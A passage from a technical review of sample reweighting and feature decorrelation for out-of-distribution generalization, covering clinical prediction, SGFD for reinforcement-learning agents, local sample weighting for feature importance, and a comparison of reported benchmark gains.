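Decorrelating weights can correct only part of such a gap. They are meant to improve the coefficients, which determine how the model ranks patients by risk. If the baseline rate is twice as high at another hospital, the ranking stays correct, but a patient whose predicted chance of surviving five years is 80% actually has a 64% chance. A test that measures only ranking would miss this error, and correcting it requires outcomes from the new hospital.

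A hospital whose patients have changed over time may have a few recent records. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, use such records to reweight earlier patients so that they resemble the recent ones. They also train the network to represent the two groups similarly. Despite the word "stable" in the title, this method is closer to importance weighting than to stable learning, because it reweights the data to match a known target population.

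### Learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learns to grasp objects in scenes where the heavier ones usually sit lower. The robot may learn to set its grip by how high an object sits instead of how much it weighs.

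Many methods for training agents across different environments teach the agent to ignore whatever varies between them. This works for a distracting background but not for the length of a robot's arm, which varies but should affect how the robot moves. Reweighting suits both cases because it keeps all the information and only removes the dependence between features.

Their method, SGFD, has to deal with strong correlations, since successive camera images are nearly alike. It therefore concentrates on the features that change between environments. A classifier learns to tell which environment an image came from, and the features that most affect its answer get a high probability $p_i$ of being changeable. SGFD then minimises

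$$\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,I_{Z_iZ_j},$$

where $I$ is StableNet's measure of dependence, with the same weighting error. The resulting weights multiply the loss that trains the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

The product $p_ip_j$ gives most emphasis to pairs in which both features change across environments. If $p=0.4$ for the background and for arm length, and 0.1 for a joint angle whose range is the same in every environment, the background's link to arm length counts four times as much as its link to the joint angle, even though the second link could be just as misleading. The classifier also requires a label for the environment each image came from, and it cannot identify an incidental feature that looks the same in all environments.

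Huang and colleagues tested SGFD on simulated animals and robots, with new background videos in some tests and altered bodies in others. They report that it outperformed existing methods, especially when the bodies changed. Changing only the background doesn't change the best action, so good performance with new videos is evidence that the agent relies less on the scenes it was trained in, at least for the kind of feature that varied during training.

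### Measuring a feature's importance

Fröhlich and colleagues use decorrelation to find out which features matter, with better prediction as a secondary benefit. Their example has an outcome $Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$ and three further features that have no effect. All features have variance 1. The two real causes have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.8. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, ranks the three irrelevant features above the real causes. The covariances explain why:

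$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,Y)=1+0.5=1.5,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(X_3,Y)=0.8+0.8=1.6.$$

An irrelevant feature $X_3$ that is strongly correlated with both causes predicts the outcome better by itself than either cause does. Weights that make $X_3$ independent of the other features reduce its covariance with the outcome to zero, while weights that do the same for the cause $X_1$ leave it with a covariance of 1, which equals its own effect.

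Local sample weighting computes separate weights for each feature it evaluates. In a random forest, it does this every time a tree chooses a feature to split the data on. In a neural network, it picks one feature for each batch, favouring those that are currently most important in the model. Computing each set of weights is therefore the original causal problem of balancing a single treatment.

The weights can still be extreme, and here the exact weights have infinite variance. For normally distributed features, this happens when a feature's correlation with its best linear prediction from the others exceeds 0.5, and in this case every feature's correlation is at least 0.8. To limit the weights, the analyst sets a minimum effective sample size $\eta$, as a share of the data. The method lowers the largest weights and spreads the excess evenly over the other examples until the effective sample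 size reaches $\eta$. Setting $\eta=1$ gives equal weights, and $\eta=0$ leaves the original weights unchanged.

In the three-valued example, setting $\eta=0.5$ changes the weights from 5 and 0.56 to 4 and 0.67. $V$ then matches $S^2$ in 60% of the weighted data instead of 50%, and its coefficient in a linear regression is 0.1 instead of zero. In simulations with random forests and image networks, local weighting consistently improved the importance scores. It also often improved predictions on shifted data, while accuracy on data like the training data stayed similar.

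### Where the gains were large

The clearest gains came from tests that deliberately broke a known correlation. Decorrelation alone added 7.6 points on HANS. StableGNN gained 6.7 points on the artificial graphs with the strongest training bias, though clustering may account for part of its gain. Gains on real molecules were mostly between zero and three points. Splitting molecules by their structural framework makes the test set unfamiliar, but nobody knows how much of the difficulty comes from correlations that reweighting could remove.

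The fake-audio results are the best evidence from recordings made under new conditions, but the improvement varies widely between detectors. On the telephone recordings, weighting the training samples cut AASIST's error by 6% and AASIST-L's by 30%, although both are versions of the same design.

The size of a gain also depends on the comparison. OOD-GNN's 0.4-point gain on MOLHIV is over the strongest competitor, whereas DePro's 7.6-point gain on HANS is over plain BERT. MoCaD, an existing method that does not require the misleading feature to be known in advance, reached 70.0% on HANS, only 0.3 points below DePro.
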